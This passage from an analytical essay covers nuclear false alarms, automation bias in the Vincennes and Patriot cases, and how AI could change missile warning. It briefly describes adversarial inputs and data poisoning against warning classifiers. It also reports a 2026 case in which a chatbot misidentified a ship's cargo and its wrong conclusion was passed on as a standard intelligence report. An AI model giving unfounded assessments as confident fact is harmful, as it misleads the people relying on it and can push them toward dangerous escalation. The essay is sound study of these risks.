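In 1979 and 1980, the strongest clue that the alarms were false was that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Having that clue owed a lot to the deliberate use of different kinds of sensor. But this check only works if the sensors are working, and in 1962 the radars that might have contradicted Moorestown were out of operation.

Sagan also worried that a false alarm might coincide with a real Soviet missile test, so that the satellites would detect a launch too. With 55 tests a year, each able to cause confusion for half an hour, the risky periods add up to roughly 27 hours a year. A false alarm at a random time would fall into one of them about once in 320 cases. Most tests also flew in harmless directions. This coincidence was therefore unlikely for any one alarm, though exercises and tests might well cluster in a period of tension.

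#### Contradictory displays

The disagreement between displays in June 1980 was mostly luck. If the chip had put the same wrong digit in every message, the command posts' displays would have matched, as they did in November 1979, and the officers would have lost one of their three main reasons for doubt. They would still have had reason to doubt the warning because the sensors had detected no missiles.

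Confusing data could also have the opposite effect, making an obvious malfunction harder to dismiss if officers are trained to expect such data before a real attack. The senators feared that stray data might appear just before an attack, and Podvig notes that an enemy might introduce it on purpose.

#### Small attacks

Petrov doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles, and this reasoning would have misled him if someone had really fired five. But doubt can prevent a war even when a launch is real. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single launch, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they might have considered it an accident. The warning system would then have worked correctly, and restraint would have depended on the leaders. Doubt based on an attack's small size offers much less protection against a false alarm like that of November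 1979, which showed a large attack.

#### The political setting

Chatham House compares the September 1983 alarm with the 1995 Norwegian rocket to examine how the security environment affects nuclear decisions. Relations were bad in 1983 and good in 1995, and officials avoided disaster both times. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of politics because the cases also differed in sensors, procedures and leaders. But they suggest that general hostility is not enough to make an attack believable, since Petrov still thought a surprise attack unlikely.

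An acute crisis would be different, because an attack would no longer be unexpected. The false alarms of large attacks in 1979 and 1980 happened outside such a crisis, which was lucky but not extraordinarily so. If serious false alarms happen at random twice a year, the chance of at least one during a 13-day crisis is about 7 percent. One still happened during the Cuban missile crisis, partly because of the extra activity the crisis caused.

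#### A real launch

The Soviet training launch of March 1980 provides the best evidence of how the system handled a real but ambiguous launch. Officers correctly assessed the launch in five minutes, but SAC had already taken its first precautions by then. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast might have allowed only five minutes of warning.

#### Disobedience

According to Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions by making their own decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol". Petrov is a doubtful example of disobedience. Kimball writes that Petrov defied standard military protocol, but in Podvig's account he checked the warning and reported his conclusion, as his job required.

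In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. About 30 command centers received it, but only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as an error. Luck is an unlikely explanation for so many crews making the same judgment. They probably knew from experience that their equipment made mistakes, and Podvig thinks such distrust helped to prevent disaster. But this safeguard is likely to weaken as the equipment becomes more reliable.

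### Reasoning from survival

The historian Francis Gavin, who is skeptical of nuclear alarmism, points out in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, despite many crises and eight more states acquiring nuclear weapons. Kimball concludes from the same history that "we were lucky."

The fact that no false alarm led to nuclear war is weak evidence for deciding between good design and luck. If there had been ten serious false alarms, each with a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 99 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would still have been 60 percent. The second estimate of the danger is 50 times the first, but survival favors the first by only about 1.7 to 1.

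A war on the scale that planners feared in 1979 might have left nobody to study the warning system, so anyone able to look back will find a history without such a war, however large the risk was. This applies less to smaller wars. A single mistaken launch or a limited exchange would have left plenty of historians, so the absence of either is weak evidence that the risk of them was low.

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars have neglected the role of luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that they should study it seriously and that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Leaders who think good management solved every past crisis may take more risks in the next one. That is a good reason not to treat survival as proof of control, but it does not show how much any particular outcome owed to luck. To judge that,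 historians need to know what officers saw and what they were about to do.

Those records are uneven even in the United States. The public did not learn of the false counts of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and the Pentagon had deleted much of it. Twenty years after the Cold War ended, NORAD's report on the November 1979 alarm was still awaiting a decision on declassification. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* warns that many incidents on both sides probably remain unreported or classified.

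The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete set, but that a fuller list could help establish a minimum level of risk. A fuller list would give a minimum number of incidents, but deriving a minimum risk from it also requires judging how close each incident came to nuclear use, which Tertrais and Sagan disagree about.

Countries that are more open will appear to have had more false alarms. In a paper on France, the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) attributes the growing public record in two other nuclear states to declassification requests and to independent researchers who have spent years checking official claims. Researchers can do little such checking for the Soviet Union because almost no documents are available.

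Yeltsin said that he used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 alarm. This is the most famous detail of the incident, but Podvig finds that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it. Some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to him the next day. If so, the alarm may never have reached the point of a presidential decision.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the militaries themselves to learn, because one department may not know what went wrong in another. Podvig cannot tell whether Soviet and Russian forces corrected their practices after past errors. Even less is known about China, whose archives on the subject are mostly closed. The lack of publicly known Chinese false alarms is therefore very weak evidence that there have been none.

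## Do people correct automated warnings or defer to them?

When Harold Brown told Carter that people would catch the computers' errors, he assumed that officers would be willing and able to contradict a machine. They were in 1979 and 1980, but in some laboratory experiments, people with an automated aid have done worse than people without one. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as incoming missiles.

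### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as a warning officer would by confirming a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as an officer would by overlooking a real attack when the display was empty.

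The opposite failure is alarm fatigue, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or sometimes to switch the alarm off. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The airport had a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over most of its range because it produced so many nuisance alarms.

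False alarms do not always make people slower to respond to true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined almost 500 warnings of possible collisions, nearly half of them false. Controllers who got more false warnings responded to the true ones no more slowly. A likely reason is that they could see the aircraft on their screens and judge each case for themselves.

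An officer can also reasonably doubt an alarm when most alarms are false, and this doubt becomes alarm fatigue only when the officer stops looking at the evidence.

### The cockpit experiments

The best-known early experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simplified flight simulator while watching gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

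Students who had the computer's help noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to report. Students without the computer noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation 65 percent of the time.

An operator who behaved like that would remove only about a third of a machine's false alarms. A second operator with the same habit would reduce them to 42 percent of the original number, but only if the two judged independently. If the second relied on the first one's approval, the extra check might remove no more.

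Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator, with no other sign of a fire. Every pilot who got the message shut down the engine, and about two thirds later remembered seeing other indications that had not been there. If warning officers can make the same mistake, their memory of seeing confirming signs is poor evidence that those signs existed.

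Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People were most likely to monitor a machine poorly when other tasks competed for their attention.

Consistent reliability can make people less likely to notice an automated system's failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, students monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that similarly found people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. These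 findings support the suspicion that the Soviet missile crews who ignored a false order in the mid-1970s did so because they were used to faulty equipment.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew.

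Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached, and one of them had received a code the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigators thought the operator had probably left the identification equipment set to the area around the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

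The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, somebody called out that the possible threat might be a commercial aircraft. A petty officer had checked the airline schedule but missed the flight.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry suggested that stress, a narrow focus on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit. The displays did not help, because the large screens did not show altitude and somebody had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The Pentagon also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle.

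Aegis showed data that should have led the crew to identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but it did not make the identification itself. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this.

The crew created the false alarm themselves from mostly correct data, rather than by deferring to a machine. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, had already independently decided that the aircraft was no threat, but Rogers fired without the benefit of that judgment.

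In December 2024 another American cruiser of the same class, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit the first. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly tracks on a contact that others were treating as an anti-ship missile. It is unclear how far automation contributed to this mistake, but the cruiser's crew had missed or misread evidence that someone outside the ship could see.

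### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks, and the system can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people in all.

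The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended towards the battery, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. It found several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover many different types.
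- The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second method of identification.
- Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

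The inquiry thought if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

In the second case, the computer reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer told the crew to ready their launchers, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The order had looked reversible, like starting a bomber's engines, and the officer did not realize that it would release a missile.

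*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings made it worse. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005 and recommended giving operators more control.

The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to produce some false alarms. The crews had trained for a heavy missile attack, in which deferring to the computer would have made more sense.

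### Does experience with AI help?

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

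People with the least experience and knowledge of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after the AI system advised them. The rate peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

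But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than guessing. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice from a system that has reportedly undergone "extensive testing and training". A better measure is whether the changes were correct. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were correct, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

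#### Military cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI system gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the civilians. (The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

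The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the AI system or analyst as thoroughly tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, though the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

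The experiment provides little evidence about whether soldiers ignore good warnings. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but this is probably wrong. The figure is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in about half of them. People therefore stuck with their first answer in roughly 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice, but many of them must have been right already and had no reason to change their answer. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

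The cadets could check the advice by looking at the picture again, but a long written answer from a chatbot is harder to check. Defense One (2026) reported on research from the Wharton business school in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

### A Chinese ship, 2026

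In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept it. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources.

According to the full story, which the website nuclear-news (2026) reposted, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

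That second step may have done as much damage as the first. Officers trust the standard format because they assume a trained analyst has checked its contents. Combining public and secret sources could also have made the conclusion look well supported, although it rested on one mistaken inference by the chatbot.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the operation was then called off. None of these accounts explains why the officials looked more closely, so it is hard to know whether a routine check worked or somebody happened to be suspicious.

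One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The source may have been exaggerating, because although boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, war would also have depended on China's response. The military commands involved did not comment. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three Democratic senators asked for an investigation a few days later, but their letter relied on press reports and did not independently confirm the episode.

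CNN's sources also thought that young analysts, who have grown up with these tools, are more likely to trust them uncritically. The West Point results suggest otherwise, although the cadets had AI training and an easy way to check the answer. The analyst was working under wartime pressure and would have had to check the original intelligence to find the mistake.

### What lets an operator overrule a machine

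More time helps little unless the operator has something to check. Rogers had nearly four minutes and still misjudged the aircraft. In 1979, the officers who doubted NORAD's simulated attack within a minute could compare it with data directly from the sensors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information faster. The paper also warns that badly designed automation could make warning systems harder to understand and lead people to surrender their judgment to them, and the extra time would then be of little use.

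The evidence also has to come from outside the system that raised the alarm. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because the ground radars showed nothing. The Patriot crew asked the Tornado to identify itself and got no answer. This seemed to confirm the computer's classification of it as a missile, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not have answered either.

The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey thought training could not prevent automation bias, while the West Point study suggests that some kinds may reduce it. Telling people to be careful probably achieves little. Practice with equipment that sometimes fails is more promising, because students in the 1993 experiment did much better when the system's reliability varied. Such practice could also show crews what a failure looks like, which the Patriot crews' training apparently did not.

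Operators also need the authority to wait, as the Pentagon's duty officer did during the Mount Hebo alarm. Rogers and the first Patriot crew could also have held their fire, but they had more to fear from waiting. Fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, with two missiles in the same waters, killing 37 sailors. The Navy removed the Stark's captain from command for failing to defend the ship.

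Penalties can push operators either to dismiss warnings or to report them. The Russian radar operators who reported the Norwegian rocket had reason to fear both raising a false alarm and missing an attack. If an organization punishes only missed attacks, its operators will report doubtful warnings. That may be acceptable when the next step is a telephone conference where somebody else can still question the warning. A Patriot crew had no such step, because accepting the computer's classification was almost the same decision as firing the missile.

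## What would artificial intelligence change in missile warning?

A military could use artificial intelligence (AI) to classify what a sensor has detected, to combine evidence from many sensors into a summary for commanders, or to trigger the response to an attack. Computers that launch missiles get most of the public attention. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that this focus distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. The Pentagon's published plans are mainly to use AI to classify and combine information.

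### What exists and what is planned

Militaries have automated parts of their nuclear operations for decades, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, mostly with rules that engineers write by hand. For example, a computer might report a missile if an object crosses both radar fans and its path meets the ground. In machine learning, engineers instead supply examples that people have labeled, and an algorithm adjusts a program until its answers match the labels. The resulting program can be more accurate than handwritten rules, but even its designers may be unable to say why it classified a particular signal as a missile.

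*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. It is unclear whether the Space Force has put it into service.

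The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to link sensors and commanders across the armed services, has three parts called "sense", "make sense" and "act". According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to "make sense", and integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the strategy's five priorities. Agahi adds that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit recently announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

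Linking these networks could bring AI-processed information to the people who judge whether an attack is under way, even if AI does not make that judgment. For this reason, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* recommends that governments examine ordinary sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear network.

No government has announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons. In 2019, however, two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, overlooks their proposal when it says that no government or strategist is advocating letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Russia may still operate a partly automated system from the Cold War.

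### Where AI could help

Analysts may struggle to keep up with data from satellites, radars and other sources during a crisis, and software can process it faster. A more accurate classifier could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

AI might be good at checking radar tracks against existing records. In 1995, software that compared each new track with recent messages could have found Norway's lost notice of its rocket launch in seconds, if someone had entered the notice into a computer. Similar software might have matched the object over Mount Hebo in 1979 to a list of rocket bodies about to fall out of orbit.

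Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. The counts that jumped from 2 to 200 to 2,020 in June 1980 would have been an easy case, although the fault was in a communications device rather than a sensor. But ordinary software can provide some of the benefits that supporters expect from AI. NORAD could have stopped those counts with a better error check, and a simple rule about the missile's range would have kept Oregon off the map of threatened areas in March 1980.

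AI could shorten the time needed to check an alarm. Officers needed almost six minutes to judge the November 1979 alarm false. If software could reach a judgment in one minute, the president would have almost five more minutes in a real attack, a large gain given that analysts think the president would have fewer than ten minutes to decide. However, independent confirmation by radar would come no sooner, because the missile would still have to rise above the radars' horizon. Leaders would lose the extra time if planners used the faster assessment to set an earlier deadline.

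Many supporters of using AI in nuclear systems want to keep it out of the launch decision. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning, in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and in strengthening human oversight. Better maintenance could also help prevent false alarms by finding a failing circuit before it causes a display to show missiles that don't exist.

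### No attacks to learn from

Engineers have plenty of data on individual missile launches, and by 1980 American computers were already comparing new launches with the infrared signatures of earlier ones. Agahi lists such comparisons among the possible uses of AI, so in this use AI would improve an old method.

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there are no data from one. In such an attack, hundreds of missiles might rise together while the attacker jammed or destroyed the sensors. To be 95 percent sure that a classifier detects at least 99 percent of attacks, engineers would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss.

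False alarms are easier to test for than missed attacks, because engineers can replay years of recorded data from periods without an attack. To be 95 percent sure that a satellite's classifier raises no more than one false alarm a century, they would need about 300 years of recordings in which it raised none. Ten satellites could supply that in 30 years. The result would cover only the kinds of clouds, fires and rockets in the recordings. Even at one false alarm a century per satellite, the ten together could still raise one every ten years.

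Both limits apply equally to handwritten rules. But engineers can write a rule from what they know about missiles, whereas machine learning needs examples, and engineers would have to simulate the examples of attacks. One danger of this is that a classifier could mistake a simulation for a real attack. When a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays in November 1979, a classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have identified it as a perfect example of an attack.

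#### The Moon as a test case

A simulation also leaves out whatever its developers do not think of. The designers of BMEWS apparently had not planned for the Moon, and when it rose over Thule, the alarm level went to its maximum. Nobody had programmed the computer to recognize the Moon, but the impact prediction depended on the laws of motion and did not produce a false missile path.

A rule based on physics can therefore reject an object that its designers never considered. A learned classifier might also have rejected the Moon because it appeared to climb so slowly, and Northrop Grumman's software uses speed as one of its clues. But it is hard to predict how a classifier will treat an object unlike any of its training examples.

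Handwritten rules can also fail on unfamiliar events, as the alarm level did at Thule, but they are usually easier to repair than learned classifiers. Once Lincoln Laboratory's team understood the Moon's echoes, it could change the radar's frequency and work out exactly which other objects the change would exclude. Engineers could retrain a neural network, the most common kind of learned classifier, on examples of the Moon. But retraining can also change how the network classifies other objects, so they would have to test it all over again.

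### What a confidence score means

Many classifiers give each possible answer a raw score and then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a classifier knows only missiles, satellites and meteors, and gives an unfamiliar object scores of 4, 1 and 0. The standard conversion raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 94 percent for "missile"

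A classifier may report a 94 percent score for "missile" even when the object is the Moon. If it has no "none of these" option, the 94 percent means only that "missile" scored far better than the other two answers. Designers can add that option, but then they need to find training examples for it.

A score can also be wrong for familiar objects when missiles are rarer in service than in the test. If missiles make up half of the signals in the test but only one in 10,000 in service, a score of 99 percent that was accurate in the test would correspond to only about a 1 percent chance that a signal in service is a missile. Engineers can correct for this if they know how rare missiles are.

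The "high confidence" of NORAD's staff during the Mount Hebo alarm was also misleading, but confidence expressed as a percentage may be harder to question than a phrase because it looks like a measurement.

### Deceiving the classifier

An enemy could look for a classifier's weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues described two methods of attack in 2019. The first is to feed a neural network data altered to make it give a wrong answer with high confidence. They knew of only partial defenses against this. The second, data poisoning, is to tamper with the training examples so that the network learns the wrong thing.

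A researcher can easily alter data by editing a digital picture, but an attacker trying to fool a missile-warning satellite would have to create the misleading signal with real heat or light, probably without a copy of the secret classifier to practice on. Poisoning the training data may be the more realistic danger, especially if engineers rely on simulations that pass through many contractors' computers.

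Attackers could also use decoys and jamming against rule-based systems. They would gain most by hiding an attack, but *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that a third party might instead fake one to start a war between its enemies. The paper cites war games in which many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so in a crisis.

### Summaries that hide disagreement

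The disagreement between NORAD's data and the sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A system that merged everything into one assessment might have hidden that disagreement. Suppose a satellite's classifier gives a 90 percent chance of an attack and a radar's gives 10 percent. Their average is 50 percent, the same as if both had given 50 percent. An officer should suspect a failed sensor in the first case and a need for more data from both in the second, but can't distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

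Officers faced a version of this problem before AI, because SAC received NORAD's analysis of the BMEWS data instead of the data themselves. A language model's written summary adds to the problem because it can sound equally fluent whether the evidence is strong, weak or contradictory. The standard format of the report on the Chinese ship's cargo may have hidden a chatbot's mistake in the same way.

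Older computer programs could also make weak evidence look stronger by turning data that people had selected into a computer's assessment. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisers, write that its users gave it selected information that tended to confirm their fears, and that its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

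Even accurate information can lead to a bad decision, because someone still has to interpret it. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes a hypothetical AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official then sees the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

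A survey asked nearly 3,000 Americans about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike would end sooner. Among people offered only a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. Among those offered only a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did. When people saw both options, support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1 percent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 percent.

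The survey suggests that the choice of options on a screen can change a decision even when every figure is correct. AI that selects or ranks what leaders see could have the same effect. However, the survey involved neither AI nor a warning of attack, and members of the public may not decide as a president would.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, was also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

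1. Somebody switched the system on.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter waited for signs of an explosion, so it was much less exposed to false alarms than a system that launches on warning. A person also still had to make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Perimeter in their abstract as a case of automated nuclear launch, but they later call it "semiautonomous", which is more accurate and fits Podvig's account.

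Less is known about Perimeter's current state. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that it can launch missiles automatically, which conflicts with the other accounts. The article also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, as saying "I believe it is operational", which is an opinion rather than proof. It is unclear whether Russia has changed the system's sensors or software, when anyone would switch it on, and how much freedom the officer in the bunker would have to refuse. An officer with strict orders to fire once the system's conditions are met would offer little protection if the system were wrong.

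Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States needs an equivalent of Perimeter because hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond. An enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation, and an automated response would remove that hope. Submarines already provide much of the same assurance of retaliation, although they too need to receive an order. The danger of an automated system would depend largely on whether, like Perimeter, it waited for nuclear explosions before responding.

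### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different reason to automate a launch. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. A computer does not factor in retaliation unless somebody programs it to. A leader who hands over the decision to a computer might therefore make the threat more believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

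The researchers tested this with three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, with a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which President Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In some cases Putin would keep control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

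| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Effect on willingness to defy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
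| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 percentage points lower |

The first experiment told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later experiments used milder wording that left this out, because a real system might let someone override the computer.

The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Russia but no more likely to think Russia would carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

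In the first experiment, members of the public thought an accidental nuclear strike was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation. The politicians put the chance at 26 percent without automation and 28 percent with it, which was not a significant difference.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same researchers, calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledges that a real government would struggle to prove it had automated anything, because it would not want to share the software and would have a reason to bluff. The paper advises NATO countries against building such a system and favors an international ban on automated launch, even though compliance might be impossible to verify.

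The experiments measure how a threatened country might react, but not whether a leader would accept the risk of making the threat. Unlike Perimeter, the system in the scenario would fire when it detected an apparent attack, without waiting for an explosion. With no person to reject it, a single false alarm during the crisis could start a nuclear war, so a leader who understood this might well prefer to bluff.

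### Commitments to human control

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording, which varies in ways that matter for missile warning. The table adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the latest US-Chinese understanding, from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

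| Commitment | Wording | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The information, and carrying out the decision |
| US defense act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
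| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US report to treaty members, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information, and carrying out the decision |
| Russian report to treaty members, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
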